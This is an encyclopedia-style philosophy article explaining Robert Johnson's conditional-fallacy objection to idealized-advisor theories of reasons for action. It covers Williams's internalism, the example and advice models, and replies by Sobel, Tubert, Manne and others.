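# Johnson's conditional-fallacy objection to idealized-advisor accounts of reasons

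## Internal reasons, idealized selves and Shope's conditional fallacy

Johnson's conditional-fallacy objection opposes theories on which a person's reasons for action depend on what she would want if she were better informed and more rational. The philosopher Robert N. Johnson raised it in "Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy" (1999), applying to reasons an error that Robert Shope had described in 1978. Johnson argued that some reasons exist only because a person is ignorant or less than fully rational. Without these faults she would not have those reasons, so the theory, he argued, wrongly implies that she does not have them now.

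From here on, "reason" means a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of an action for a person, whether or not she notices it. A motivating reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), answers the question why she did what she did. The two can easily differ. The fact that the last train goes at eleven is a reason for a guest to leave the party at half past ten, even if she doesn't know the timetable. If she leaves then out of boredom, her boredom explains why she left, not the timetable.

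### Williams's internalism

Internalism is the view that a person has a reason to act only if the action is suitably connected to her motivation. The modern debate began with Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), which distinguishes two readings of "A has a reason to φ", where φ stands for any action verb. On the internal reading, the sentence is false unless A has some motive that φ-ing would serve. On the external reading, it can be true without any such motive. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story. Owen's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that pride requires him to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. His family might well say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they would not take it back if they learned that enlisting would serve none of his motives. They must therefore mean it externally,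 and Williams finds it very plausible that all external reason statements are false.

The motives Williams has in mind include loyalties, emotional dispositions and projects, many of them for the benefit of other people, so this does not make reasons selfish. Nor does every desire give rise to a reason. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. It is natural to say that he has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, and merely believes he has one. There is some pressure to say otherwise, because if he does drink it, his desire and belief explain his action in just the way that reasons do. Williams sides with the natural description, because the alternative would make reasons a matter of explanation alone and cut them off from the agent's rationality. So a desire gives a person no reason if it rests on a false belief (he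 wants to drink what is in this bottle), or if he is wrong that the action would satisfy it (he wants gin, and this will not get him any).

A person may also have a reason without knowing it, because she lacks some fact that would dispose her to act if she knew it. Williams limits this to facts that bear fairly closely on what she is doing; otherwise, one should say only that she *would* have a reason if she knew. Deliberation can change her motives in other ways. She may work out what would make for an entertaining evening, fit two projects into one week, or imagine an outcome so concretely that she stops wanting it.

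Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, quotes Williams's later formula, which says that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach the conclusion to do it by "a sound deliberative route" from the motivations she already has. Sound deliberation corrects mistakes of fact and of reasoning. It does not add prudential or moral concerns she lacks, so someone who cares about neither prudence nor morality may deliberate soundly and remain unmoved by both.

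Williams's main argument for internalism starts from what Sobel calls the explanation condition, that a person's reason must be something she could act on, so that it could explain her action. An external reason for Owen to enlist would hold even while he was wholly unmoved by it. Williams argues that the fact that Owen had this reason could therefore never by itself explain anything he did.

Sobel doubts that the explanation condition can support internalism. If it requires only that the consideration move the agent to act in some possible world, an externalist can accept it. Radical brain surgery might give someone who has no interest in counting blades of grass a desire to count them, and the considerations in favour of counting would then meet the condition. If instead the consideration must be able to move her after sound deliberation from the motives she actually has, Owen's supposed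 reason fails, but the condition is then internalism itself and cannot be an argument for it. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, agrees that the argument is "perplexingly weak" on its standard interpretations, and concludes that readers have misunderstood it. One can still find the condition attractive without thinking that it proves internalism, since a consideration that a person could not possibly act on is a strange sort of reason for her to have.

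### From actual desires to an idealized self

The petrol case shows why a person's actual desires are too crude a test of her reasons: some rest on mistakes, and others are missing only because she does not know enough. The obvious remedy is to appeal instead to the desires she would have in a better condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories counterfactual and lists several accounts of that condition. For Richard Brandt it is having been through "cognitive psychotherapy", for Christine Korsgaard practical rationality, and for John McDowell ideal virtue. The most common proposal is full information.

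That proposal has older roots in theories of a person's good. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, identified a man's future good on the whole with what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of every line of conduct open to him. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, sets this beside Peter Railton's 1986 formula, on which someone's good consists in what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and with no errors of thought or of instrumental rationality. On Sobel's reading of Sidgwick, the informed man simply desires things, whereas Railton's informed man considers his present situation and wants something for himself as he is in it.

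Both formulas are about what is good for someone, which may differ from what she has reason to do. Michael Smith gave a corresponding account of reasons in his paper "Internal Reasons". According to the summary in Hills (2008), *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, the internalist requirement concerns what a fully rational version of an agent would desire her real-world counterpart to do. Smith idealized agents to correct their mistakes, but also because, if reasons depend on whatever a person happens to want, a tyrant whose desires would be served by genocide may have no reason to refrain from it. Smith was optimistic that fully informed agents who resolved the conflicts among their desires would all converge on the same desires, wherever they began. In that case, the tyrant has the same reason to refrain as everyone else. Richard Joyce accepts much of Smith's theory but not the convergence,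 because he thinks the desires agents end up with depend on the desires they start with.

Williams justified building information into the internalist's test for reasons by arguing that any rational deliberator already has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel objects that this shows at most that the deliberator has a reason to *become* informed. Even if all rational people wanted to look at great paintings rather than cheap copies, it would not follow that sound deliberation is deliberation in front of great paintings. Sobel does not dispute that sound deliberation involves knowing the facts; he rejects only this argument for it. But a reason to become informed is awkward for the theory, because that kind of reason disappears once we imagine the person informed.

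To see the difficulty exactly, call the person whose reasons are in question A, with all her real ignorance and faults, and call the same person with full information and full rationality A+. The plainest theory that joins internalism to idealization is then what may be called simple idealized internalism:

> A has a reason to φ *only if* A would be motivated to φ if A were fully informed and fully rational.

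A more ambitious theory, which Robertson calls naïve subjectivism, replaces "only if" with "if and only if". This turns a necessary condition into a full analysis, on which the motivation of A+ is both necessary and sufficient for A to have the reason.

Different cases refute the two claims. Refuting the "only if" claim requires a false negative, a case in which A has a reason but A+ would feel no motivation. Hyun (2015) discusses one in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, a slightly changed version of the petrol case. The man with the glass has a reason to find out what is in it, but a fully informed version of him already knows and so has no motivation to find out. Such a case also refutes the full analysis, which includes the "only if" claim.

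A false positive, where A+ would be motivated although A has no reason, refutes only the full analysis. In *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, Suikkanen retells a well-known example about a squash player who cannot shake hands with his opponent after losing a match without losing his temper and hitting her. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would want to go over and shake hands. As he is, he had better stay away. Suikkanen directs the example at an analysis of goodness, but it works equally well against the "if" half of an analysis of reasons. Someone who defends only the "only if" claim can accept the example, because they never held that A+'s motivation was enough to give A a reason.

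Neither claim is quite Williams's. Robertson points out that Williams's formula concerns what the agent *could* conclude by sound deliberation, whereas the counterfactual concerns what she *would* be motivated to do if she knew every fact. For example, a man who knows that he is ignorant of something could soundly decide to go to the library because of that ignorance, but he would not be motivated to go if he knew everything.

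### The conditional fallacy

Shope's "The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy" is about a style of definition that philosophers use far beyond the theory of reasons. Robertson notes that Shope finds the fallacy in many contexts and does not explicitly discuss reasons for action. These definitions explain what a thing is actually like by what would happen to it in other circumstances. Suikkanen writes the general form like this: X is F if and only if, and just because, if X were in circumstances C, then X would be G. On one account of colour, for example, a thing is red if and only if it would seem red to normal observers who looked at it in standard conditions. The statement on the left, which the philosopher wants to explain, is the analysandum, and the conditional on the right is the analysans.

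Suikkanen credits Mark Johnston with the example of a shy chameleon that is green when unobserved but blushes red whenever people look at it. On the account, the chameleon's colour depends on how it would seem to normal observers who looked at it in good light. It would seem red, since their looking would turn it red. The account therefore implies that the chameleon is red even while it sits unobserved on a leaf. This is false, and the mistake arises because observing the chameleon changes the colour that the test was meant to detect, even when the observers and the light are normal.

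The same problem arises in reverse for the man with the glass. He has a reason to find out what he is holding, but the test makes him fully informed. This removes the ignorance that gave him the reason, and with it his motivation to find out.

In the passage that Hyun quotes, Johnson describes the fallacy broadly, as the overlooking of "dependencies between the analysandum and the antecedent and consequent of the conditional". The antecedent is the "if" part and the consequent the "then" part. The description is deliberately broad because the "if" part can cause problems in more than one way, as two of Hyun's cases against Kate Manne's theory show. On Manne's theory, a person has a reason to act only if she would end up at least somewhat motivated to do so after an ideal conversation with an ideal advisor. Hyun's Ms. Introvert is lonely and has an excellent reason to ring an old friend, but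 any conversation exhausts her for weeks. After talking to the advisor, she has had enough company and does not want to ring anyone. The conversation removes her loneliness, and so her reason to ring. Mrs. Prideful is hungry and has a reason to eat a snack, but whenever she meets someone far more rational than she is, she becomes depressed and loses all her ordinary concerns. After the conversation she does not want the snack, though she is presumably as hungry as before. Here the "if" part directly prevents the "then" part without removing her reason to eat.

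The conditional fallacy is a mistake in framing an analysis, rather than a bad inference, which is what "fallacy" usually means in logic. A philosopher who commits it overlooks how making the "if" part of a conditional true would affect the thing being analysed. Someone who accepts the account of colour above and infers that the chameleon on its leaf is red has reasoned validly from a true conditional, but the conclusion is false because the account is false. An analysis does not commit the fallacy just because it uses this kind of conditional. A similar account restricted to the many things that are not shy might get every case right. To show that an analysis of reasons commits the fallacy, a critic has to give an example of a person who has a reason but whose idealized self lacks the motivation, or the reverse.

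Suikkanen describes two general repairs that other philosophers devised for properties like colour and fragility, but neither fits reasons well. David Lewis holds fixed, throughout the test, whatever underlies the property in the actual case. For the chameleon, that would mean keeping its skin as it is on the leaf. But what underlies the man's reason to examine his glass includes his ignorance of its contents, and nobody can hold that fixed while giving him full information. Crispin Wright moves the condition to the front: if circumstances C obtain, then X is F if and only if X is G. Applied to reasons, this becomes the claim that *if* A is fully informed and rational, she has a reason to φ just in case she is motivated to φ. That may well be true, but it applies only to A+. It does not cover people who are not fully informed and rational, and they are the people whose reasons the theory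 was meant to explain.

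## Johnson's cases, and whether a milder idealization escapes them

Johnson's best-known example is a man who wakes up one morning believing that he is James Bond. He has an excellent reason to see a psychiatrist, namely that he is suffering from a delusion. A fully informed and fully rational version of him would know that he is not James Bond, so he would have no delusion to treat and no wish for treatment. According to Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Johnson used the case against theories that ask the idealized self for advice. But it also counts against simple idealized internalism:

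1. The deluded man has a reason to see a psychiatrist.
2. He has this reason only because he is deluded.
3. If he were fully informed and fully rational, he would not be deluded, so he would not be motivated to see a psychiatrist.
4. According to simple idealized internalism, he has a reason to see a psychiatrist only if he would be motivated to see one if he were fully informed and fully rational.
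5. So, on that theory, he has no reason to see a psychiatrist, which contradicts step 1.

The contradiction follows from steps 1, 3 and 4 alone. Step 2 explains how it arises, and a critic can use it to construct further cases by finding a failing that gives someone a reason to act and then imagining her without it. Since step 3 is hard to dispute, an internalist has to either change the theory or deny that the man has a reason.

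In the passage Hyun quotes, Johnson gives this pattern as one instance of the conditional fallacy. The claim being analyzed is "obviously true", but the conditional is false because its "if" part is "in some way incompatible" with its "then" part. Here, a man cannot be fully rational and also want treatment for a delusion he knows he does not have.

Most reasons of this kind are more ordinary. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, mentions reasons to seek information, like that of the man with the glass of petrol, and reasons to become more rational. Someone who keeps making logical mistakes has a reason to take a logic course, but nobody who reasoned perfectly would want to. (Sušnik traces this example to Johnson's 2003 reply to his critics and to earlier work by Eric Wiland.) A bad reasoner may well know that he is one and enrol for that reason, whereas the man who thinks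 he is James Bond seems unable to visit a psychiatrist for the reason that he is deluded, since he does not think he is. This difference matters when a theory's idealized advisor is less than perfect.

The example of the angry squash player, which Gary Watson invented and Michael Smith adapted, raises problems of both false positives and false negatives. According to Tubert and Suikkanen, it is a false positive because the full analysis implies that the player has a reason to shake his opponent's hand, when he instead has reason to walk off the court and calm down. But this may not be a false positive, since he may have some reason to shake hands that the danger outweighs.

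The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same player to give a false negative. He has a reason *not* to cross the court, because he might hit his opponent. If he were fully rational, he could cross safely, and this consideration would not keep him away. Someone who defends just the "only if" claim can ignore the handshake, but still has to account for the player's reason to stay where he is.

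The theory still runs into trouble if it asks what the rational man would want *in the angry man's situation*. Sušnik explains why with a puzzle from R. M. Hare about imagining oneself in another person's shoes: "Are the likes and dislikes part of the shoes or not?" If the angry man's temper is not part of his situation, his rational self faces a different situation, in which shaking hands is safe. If his temper is part of it, nobody in that situation can be fully rational.

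### Williams's less idealized deliberator

These cases all assume full information and full rationality, whereas Williams asked only for sound deliberation. Teresa Robertson complains that Johnson "seems to equate" Williams's view with the simple theory. On her reading, Williams's deliberator needs only enough information and rationality to reason soundly from the agent's motives to the action, and can be ignorant or even irrational about other things.

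This makes a large difference to the ordinary cases. Suppose things will go badly for someone unless she gets certain information. Robertson counts this fact as relevant to her deliberation, and once she knows it, she will be motivated to look for the information she still lacks. Similarly, the man with the glass needs to learn only that he may be wrong about what is in it. The bad reasoner needs to reason well just once, about the course. Even the squash player could conclude, while still furious, that he had better leave.

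Mark van Roojen had already proposed what he called "a somewhat less idealized account" in 2000. Robertson reports that his examples, like the information-seeking case, count against something like the simple theory but not against a less idealized one. Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, lists two other papers from the same exchange, by Michael Brady (2000) and Joshua Gert (2002), and Johnson's 2003 reply to all three.

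Williams himself used a version of the objection against John McDowell, whose test for reasons involves a fully virtuous person, so the milder reading is not an after-the-fact rescue by Williams's defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams observed that people who fall short of full virtue have reasons that a fully virtuous person lacks. For instance, a man who cannot stop after one drink has a reason to stay out of the pub that a temperate man does not.

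But Williams also conceded, in a passage that Sušnik quotes, that such problems "can always in principle arise" as long as the improved agent differs at all from the actual one. An internalist has to keep some difference, because otherwise the man who wants gin would have a reason to drink the petrol. Williams's remark therefore suggests that a critic who looks hard enough will find a reason that does not survive the idealization.

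The word "could" in Williams's formula makes such a reason harder to find than one might expect. Robertson brings this out in a reply to Sobel, who had argued from reasons that a person cannot have and be moved by at the same time. Let P be "this consideration gives A a reason to φ", let Q be "A φs because this consideration moves her", and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". Williams's claim then has the form

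> P → ◇Q

where the possibilities that count are those in which A deliberates soundly from her actual motives. Sobel's reasons are ones for which P and Q can never be true together, or ¬◇(P ∧ Q). The two claims are compatible. A woman who is asleep could be awake, although she could not be asleep and awake at once. To refute Williams, a critic needs a case in which A has the reason but could not be moved by it under *any* sound deliberation, whether or not she would still have the reason then.

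The man who thinks he is James Bond looks like such a case. In Julia Markovits's version of the argument, which Brunero quotes, if the fact of the delusion could move the man to seek help, he would no longer be convinced that he was James Bond. Brunero replies that this "isn't airtight". People can hold inconsistent beliefs, so the man might believe both that he is James Bond and that he is deluded, and deliberate from the second belief to the conclusion that he needs help. Hille Paakkunainen and Kieran Setiya had already made the same observation. It helps Williams only if a man who contradicts himself about who he is can still deliberate soundly about seeing the psychiatrist. That is not absurd, since he may reason impeccably from his true belief that he is deluded, but Williams wanted sound deliberation to correct errors of fact, and the man's belief that he is James Bond is a serious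 one.

### Reasons that sound deliberation would destroy

Critics have therefore looked for cases in which even modest improvements to the agent remove the reason. Simon Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, discusses one from Elijah Millgram about a man called Archie, who is so insensitive that he will upset the mourners if he attends a funeral. This is a reason for him to stay away, but his insensitivity prevents him from seeing it. Millgram argues that if Archie were able to think that he had better not go because he would only make things worse, he would be sensitive enough not to have the reason. This last step is weak, because a friend could tell Archie that he always upsets people at funerals, and Archie could stay at home on the friend's word without becoming any more tactful.

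Teresa Robertson's own counterexample closes this kind of gap by stipulation. Emma has a brain condition that makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain to anyone who can deliberate soundly in even a single case. Intuitively, Emma has a reason to take it. But if she could deliberate soundly about this pill and nothing else, it would cause her that pain, so she would have no motivation to take it. The bad reasoner, by contrast, could still take the logic course after reasoning well just once.

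Robertson calls the case contrived and claims only that it appears to be a counterexample. She adds in a note that this appearance may be misleading, and that she cannot yet give a definitive answer. One could question whether Emma has a reason at all. The pill would obviously be good for her, but medicine can be good for a baby without the baby having a reason to swallow it, and Emma is no more able than a baby to weigh considerations.

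No such doubt arises about Nate, an ordinary man whom Mark Schroeder describes in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). Nate loves successful surprise parties in his honour and cannot stand unsuccessful ones. Unknown to him, there is a surprise party for him in the living room, which seems to be a reason for him to go in. If someone tells him about it, the reason disappears. Simon Robertson divides the difficulty into two parts. Once Nate knows about the party, it cannot surprise him, so he cannot go in for the sake of a real surprise. He could in principle still go in for an unsuccessful surprise party, but he hates those too much. Telling Nate only the relevant facts does not help, because the relevant fact is that there is a party.

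Brunero considers a defence that borrows van Roojen's strategy. It holds fixed Nate's ignorance of the party, which gives him the reason, and adds only the knowledge that going into the living room would be fun. Nate would then go in because it would be fun, so he does have a reason to go in, though the reason is the fun rather than the party. Brunero replies with a case in which the room is so decrepit and dull that only a surprise party could make it fun. If Nate learned that going in would be fun, he would work out why, which would spoil the surprise.

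Other internalists accept that the party could not move Nate, but deny that it is a reason for him to go into the room. Setiya suggests, about a related example, that such a fact is a reason for the person to be *glad* if he goes in, but not a reason to go in. Paakkunainen suggests that it may simply be good if Nate goes in. She argues that if he had a decisive reason to go in, he could do what he ought to do only by accident, however wise and well informed he was and however well he deliberated, and she finds this hard to believe.

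Brunero makes three points in reply. The first starts from the intuition that Nate ought to go into the living room, in the sense in which Williams's man ought not to drink the petrol. People ought to do what they have most reason to do, so if neither the party nor anything else is a reason for Nate to go in, it is false that he ought to, even if he would be glad afterwards that he did.

Next, Brunero compares Nate with Kate, who loves surprise parties but doesn't mind if the surprise fails. Both go in unsuspecting and have a wonderful time. On the internalist's view, Kate did what she ought to have done and Nate did not, merely because Nate would have stayed out if someone had spoiled the surprise. It is hard to see why that should matter, since nobody did spoil it.

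Brunero's last point is that such accidents are familiar. If the glass contains an undetectable poison instead of petrol, the man can do as he ought only by luck, perhaps because something distracts him from his drink. Brunero admits that the parallel is imperfect, since a fully informed version of the man could deliberate his way to refusing the poison, while no version of Nate can deliberate his way to the party. The poison case therefore weakens Paakkunainen's argument but does not quite refute it. Still, the comparison with Kate is difficult to answer. Even Simon Robertson, who defends the principle that people must be able to act for their reasons, thinks the existing defences of it against such cases are inadequate. He also suspects there may be many more such cases, for example among reasons of modesty and humility. Flatly denying that the person has a reason is also much less attractive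 outside the surprise party case, since few people would say that a bad reasoner has no reason to take a logic course.

Kate Manne's theory, which tests reasons by a conversation with an ideal advisor, keeps the idealization small in another way, because the person herself need not be well informed or especially rational beforehand. Brunero explains that this attracts Manne because an advisor who reasons *with* someone treats her as entitled to make her own decisions, and stops treating her that way when the advisor presses considerations that could never move her.

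Manne foresaw that a complete conversation would leave the man with the glass nothing to investigate. She answers that a much shorter conversation is also possible, in which the advisor mentions that the stuff is not what he thinks it is and asks whether he would like to know what it is. He would, so the advisor recommends that he find out, and he is then motivated to investigate. Hyun takes Manne's considered view to be that *some* conversation with the advisor, perhaps a brief one, must leave the person motivated. This resembles Williams's "could", because it allows the improvement to stop before it removes the reason.

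Hyun accepts that this deals with the petrol case, and adjusts the two cases against Manne accordingly. Even the shortest conversation now exhausts Ms. Introvert, so she no longer wants to ring her friend after talking to the advisor. Mrs. Prideful now becomes depressed as soon as she talks to someone far more rational than she is, and loses interest in her snack however brief the conversation. Hyun also attacks the claim from which Manne derives the theory, that a person's reasons are the considerations her ideal advisor would be apt to cite. Ms. Introvert's reason to ring her friend is that she is lonely, but by the time the advisor could cite this, she has company and is no longer lonely.

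Neither woman's case is a problem for Williams, since both women can deliberate alone. The cases are problems for Manne because Hyun designed them around the one thing Manne's test requires, a conversation, just as Robertson designed the case of Emma's pill around sound deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objections of this kind will plausibly work against any non-trivial theory that ties reasons to what a person would be motivated to do under certain conditions. A trivial theory can escape them. For example, a person would no doubt be motivated by each of her reasons if she were motivated by all of them, but this puts no limit on what her reasons could be.

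## Asking the idealized self for advice, and what that costs

Simple idealized internalism goes wrong because it looks to what A+ would want to do herself, and she no longer has A's failings. But A+ can also have wishes about A. Peter Railton and Michael Smith therefore treat her as an advisor. In the terms that Sušnik takes from Smith, this replaces an example model with an advice model:

On the *example model*, A has a reason to φ in circumstances C if and only if A's idealized self, A+, would want to φ herself in C. On the *advice model*, A has a reason to φ in C if and only if A+ would want A to φ in C.

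An internalist who wants only a necessary condition can replace "if and only if" with "only if" in either formula. In the squash case, A+ would want to shake hands herself, but she knows about A's temper and so wants A to leave the court, which is the right verdict. A+ can also want A to take a logic course or see a psychiatrist, although A+ needs neither.

The change also removes some false positives. Sobel borrows an example from James Griffin about what is good for a person. A fully informed version of A would have a trained palate, and might greatly prefer an expensive wine that tastes to A just like a cheap one. That preference doesn't show that the expensive wine is better for A. An advisor can take A's actual palate into account.

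Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, gives a newer argument for the advice model, which works even if A can do what A+ would do. Imagine a man who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. In the long run, an apple would give him more pleasure than a chocolate, so his idealized self would eat the apple. But the man finds the chocolate so tempting that he could choose the apple only through painful self-control. According to the example model, he has most reason to eat the apple however much the effort hurts. An advisor would weigh that pain against the extra pleasure and, if the pain were bad enough, would prefer that he eat the chocolate.

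The advice model needs careful wording because Railton's formula concerns what A+ would want A to *want* or pursue, and Sobel points out that wanting something can have useful side effects. Suppose an insomniac falls asleep only when she is trying to stay awake. Her idealized self might want her to want to stay awake, even though staying awake would not be good for her.

### Johnson's dilemma

Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and advice for the practically rational*, objects that the advice model is not a form of internalism. In a passage Tubert quotes, he complains that it "connects reasons to advice", whereas internalism connects them to motivation. A+ has what he calls an "advising" desire, which is a desire that A do something. A+ is not on the squash court, so her desire that A leave is not a desire to leave. A, who is on the court, may be too angry to want to leave. The model therefore gives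 A a reason to leave without implying that anyone is motivated to do so.

This shows only that the motivation may be missing. Johnson's 1999 paper, as Sušnik reports it, uses the man who thinks he is James Bond to argue that the motivation may be impossible. His idealized self would advise him to get medical help, but the fact that he is deluded could not motivate either of them to get it. He might still go to the hospital, perhaps because he thinks an enemy agent works there, but the fact that he is deluded would not be what motivated him.

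Anyone who wants to base reasons on a fully idealized self therefore faces a dilemma. The example model commits the conditional fallacy because A+ lacks some of A's reasons. The advice model preserves those reasons, but some of them may be unable to move either A or A+, which violates Williams's explanation condition. According to Tubert, Johnson prefers the example model because he thinks the best versions of the advice model collapse into it. If he is right, those versions also face the example model's counterexamples.

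How serious the second problem is depends on what one wanted from internalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of theory. On the first, a reason requires some fact about what the agent is or could be moved to do. On the second, it requires a desire or similar state, whether or not that state moves anyone. The encyclopedia places Smith's theory in the second group. The advice model still connects A's reasons to a desire, A+'s desire about what A does, but it drops the connection to what A could be moved to do, which Williams's explanation condition requires.

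Sušnik doubts that a connection to the advisor's desires is enough to make the reasons internal. If the advisor only has to be well informed and rational, an impartial stranger could give the advice, and it is unclear why A's reasons should depend on A+ in particular. Smith's earlier theory suggests an answer. If all ideal reasoners would end up with the same desires, it would not matter whose idealized self gave the advice.

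Smith now rejects the argument he gave in *The Moral Problem* (1994) for thinking that ideal reasoners would converge in their desires. He expected them to argue their way to the same beliefs about what is desirable, with their desires following their beliefs. He now considers two excellent philosophers, whom he calls Shinger and Shcanlon. Each examines the other's premises and finds good grounds, by his own standards, for rejecting them, and one ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. To say that one of them is not an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to say whose premises were credible. He cannot do so by appealing to what is really desirable, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish this. In 1994 he tried to exclude bad reasoners as guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now concedes that he could not say what these faults were without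 assuming the answer.

Smith keeps the advice model and the broader theory that what is desirable depends on what people would desire if their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. He also argues, on new grounds, that every ideal agent must desire that all agents be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and must desire not to interfere when they do. Beyond these two desires, ideal agents may want different things, so it matters again whose idealized self is advising. A stranger could still give A excellent advice, but only by working out what A+ would want for her.

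### Sobel's alternative: give up internalism

Sobel reached much the same view of the advice model as Johnson did, apparently independently. In the last note of his 2001 paper, Sobel says he read Johnson's 1999 article too late to discuss it, and calls its arguments compelling. But Sobel thinks the advice model is clearly better than the example model, and concludes that internalism is false.

Sobel's argument depends on what he calls fragile reasons, which are reasons that A has and A+ lacks. Johnson's cases involve reasons like this. Sobel expects them to be common, because turning an ordinary person into an ideal advisor takes extreme changes. His own example is a food with a singular taste that people are glad to have tried but never want again. A+ knows the taste, so she would recommend the food to A but doesn't want to eat it herself. Sobel suggests that A's reason to try it may even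 be "superfragile", meaning that nobody can have the reason and be moved by it at the same time.

Sobel loses little by giving up internalism, because he wants to defend subjectivism, the view that A's reasons exist *because of* her desires and other motivations. Internalism is only the claim that reasons and motivation go together. Sobel illustrates the difference with the American folk belief that if a groundhog goes back into its hole on 2 February, there will be six more weeks of winter. Nobody thinks the groundhog makes the winter last. Similarly, someone could hold that informed desires reliably indicate a person's reasons without creating them. This is why Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, can accept internalism although she disagrees with Williams about where reasons come from. Conversely, a subjectivist can reject internalism by holding that A's reasons depend on what A+ wants for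 her, even if nobody is moved to act.

Robertson thinks that neither kind of reason refutes internalism, since a consideration that gives A a reason now might move her in some other situation where she no longer had the reason. Robertson also denies that the singular taste is superfragile. A's reason to try the food is that it has this unusual taste and she has never tried it. She could learn this from a friend and try the food because of it, and she would still have the reason until the first bite. According to Tubert, Sobel later replied that people can appreciate some considerations only through first-hand experience. Robertson remembers Harry Frankfurt suggesting a possible example to her, that perhaps only someone who has raised a child can see that it is a valuable experience. She has some sympathy with the idea but thinks it is strictly untrue. Tubert agrees, since a person could be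 convinced by someone she trusts. That seems right, because the explanation condition requires only that the consideration could move A, and people often act on facts whose importance they take on trust.

Robertson's reply defends Williams, whose formula already limits A's reasons to those she could act on after sound deliberation. The reply does not by itself help the advice model, which has no such limit. A+ might want A to do something that A could never do for the reason A+ has in mind. A defender of the advice model has to rule this out to remain an internalist.

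### Tubert's repair

Tubert does so by specifying what A+ must treat as part of A's circumstances. On her version, A has a reason to φ in C if and only if A+ would advise A to φ in C, where C includes A's capabilities and *unmotivated* desires. Her advisor only needs to deliberate soundly about the matter in question and does not have to be perfectly rational.

A motivated desire depends on other desires through reasoning. For example, someone wants to take the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach and thinks the bus goes there. If she learns that it doesn't, she should stop wanting to take it. If she just woke up wanting to be at the beach, that desire is unmotivated. It doesn't depend on reasoning that an advisor could correct, so A+ has to take it as given. In the petrol case, the man's desire for a gin and tonic is unmotivated, so A+ respects it. A+ doesn't respect his desire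 to drink what is in the glass, because it depends on a false belief.

Tubert's answer to Johnson is that A has some motivation that could lead her to follow A+'s advice, since A+ bases that advice on what A already wants. Tubert revises the explanation condition accordingly, so that a consideration gives A a reason to φ in C only if, in some possible world, it moves A to φ in C. The revised condition excludes Sobel's case of brain surgery that makes someone want to count blades of grass, because the surgery would change her unmotivated desires.

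But having a relevant desire is not always enough. The man who thinks he is James Bond presumably wants to be healthy, yet that desire cannot lead him to see a psychiatrist while he believes he is well. For such cases Tubert relies on A's capacities. Philip Pettit and Smith had argued that the advice model allows for external reasons, which A has when A+ wants her to do something because of considerations that A cannot recognize or respond to. Tubert replies that their own treatment of the squash player rules this out. Because he cannot control himself, A+ does not want him to shake hands. By the same logic, A+ should not advise A to act on any consideration that A cannot respond to.

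But these two inabilities are different. If the squash player approaches his opponent, he will hit her, so A+ has a good reason to want him to stay away. The deluded man would benefit from seeing a psychiatrist whatever brought him there, so A+ has a good reason to want him to go, even if his being deluded could never be his reason for going. Tubert can disregard this wish only because she counts just the desires that A+ would express in sincere advice, which must address the rational part of A. She defends this restriction against Eric Wiland, who objected that advisors do not always recommend what they want. In his example, a therapist tells a couple to abstain from sex so that they will have more of it. Tubert says that the therapist is manipulating the couple as a form of treatment, not advising them.

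This restriction reconnects the advice model to motivation, but the deluded man then has a reason to see a psychiatrist only if he can realize that he needs one. Sušnik, who defends Williams, similarly accepts that the man may have a reason to get help if he still has enough true beliefs about his past to start doubting that he is James Bond, but has none if he has no way of finding out that anything is wrong. This is consistent, but it is hard to believe that a partial delusion gives someone a reason to see a psychiatrist and a complete one does not.

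### What the advisor should hold fixed

Ignorance raises a further problem about A's circumstances. Suppose A has to choose between a safe option that pays 60 and a risky one that, as far as she knows, is equally likely to pay 100 or nothing. In fact it will pay 100. For 5, she can first run a test that reveals what the risky option will pay.

| What A does | Expected payoff, given what A knows | Actual payoff |
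|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe option | 60 | 60 |
| Takes the risky option without testing | 50 | 100 |
| Tests, then takes the better option | 75 | 95 |

If A tests, she is equally likely to learn that she can get 100 or that she must settle for 60. The average is 80, or 75 after she pays for the test. Without the test, she could expect at most 60, so she seems to have a good reason to run it. But A+ already knows that the risky option pays 100 and would take it without testing. On the example model, A therefore has no reason to test, which is the usual false negative.

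The advice model's implications are less clear. A+ ranks A's options by their actual payoffs, so she most wants A to take the risky option without testing (100), then to test (95), then to take the safe option (60). If A+ can want A to do any of the three, she will want A to take the risky option without testing. But if A will take the safe option unless she tests, A+ will want her to test.

Defenders of deliberative accounts such as Williams's have argued that ideal advisor accounts risk an error closely related to the conditional fallacy. The example shows one way this could happen. A+ can still want things for A, but her full information can keep her from recommending a test that is useful only to someone who lacks that information. They add that advisor accounts can avoid the error only by accepting the idea behind deliberative accounts, in which case they are no great improvement. Tubert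 accepts much of Williams's view but still sees a use for the advisor, who can deliberate soundly on A's behalf when A's failings prevent her from doing so.

A+ could judge the options by what A knows. She would then recommend the test, because 75 is the highest expected payoff. But if she also relied on the man's beliefs in the petrol case, she would advise him to drink, since he is convinced that the glass contains gin. Tubert's list doesn't settle the matter either. A can choose the risky option, and it would best satisfy her unmotivated desires, so an advisor who held only her abilities and those desires fixed would apparently tell her to skip the test.

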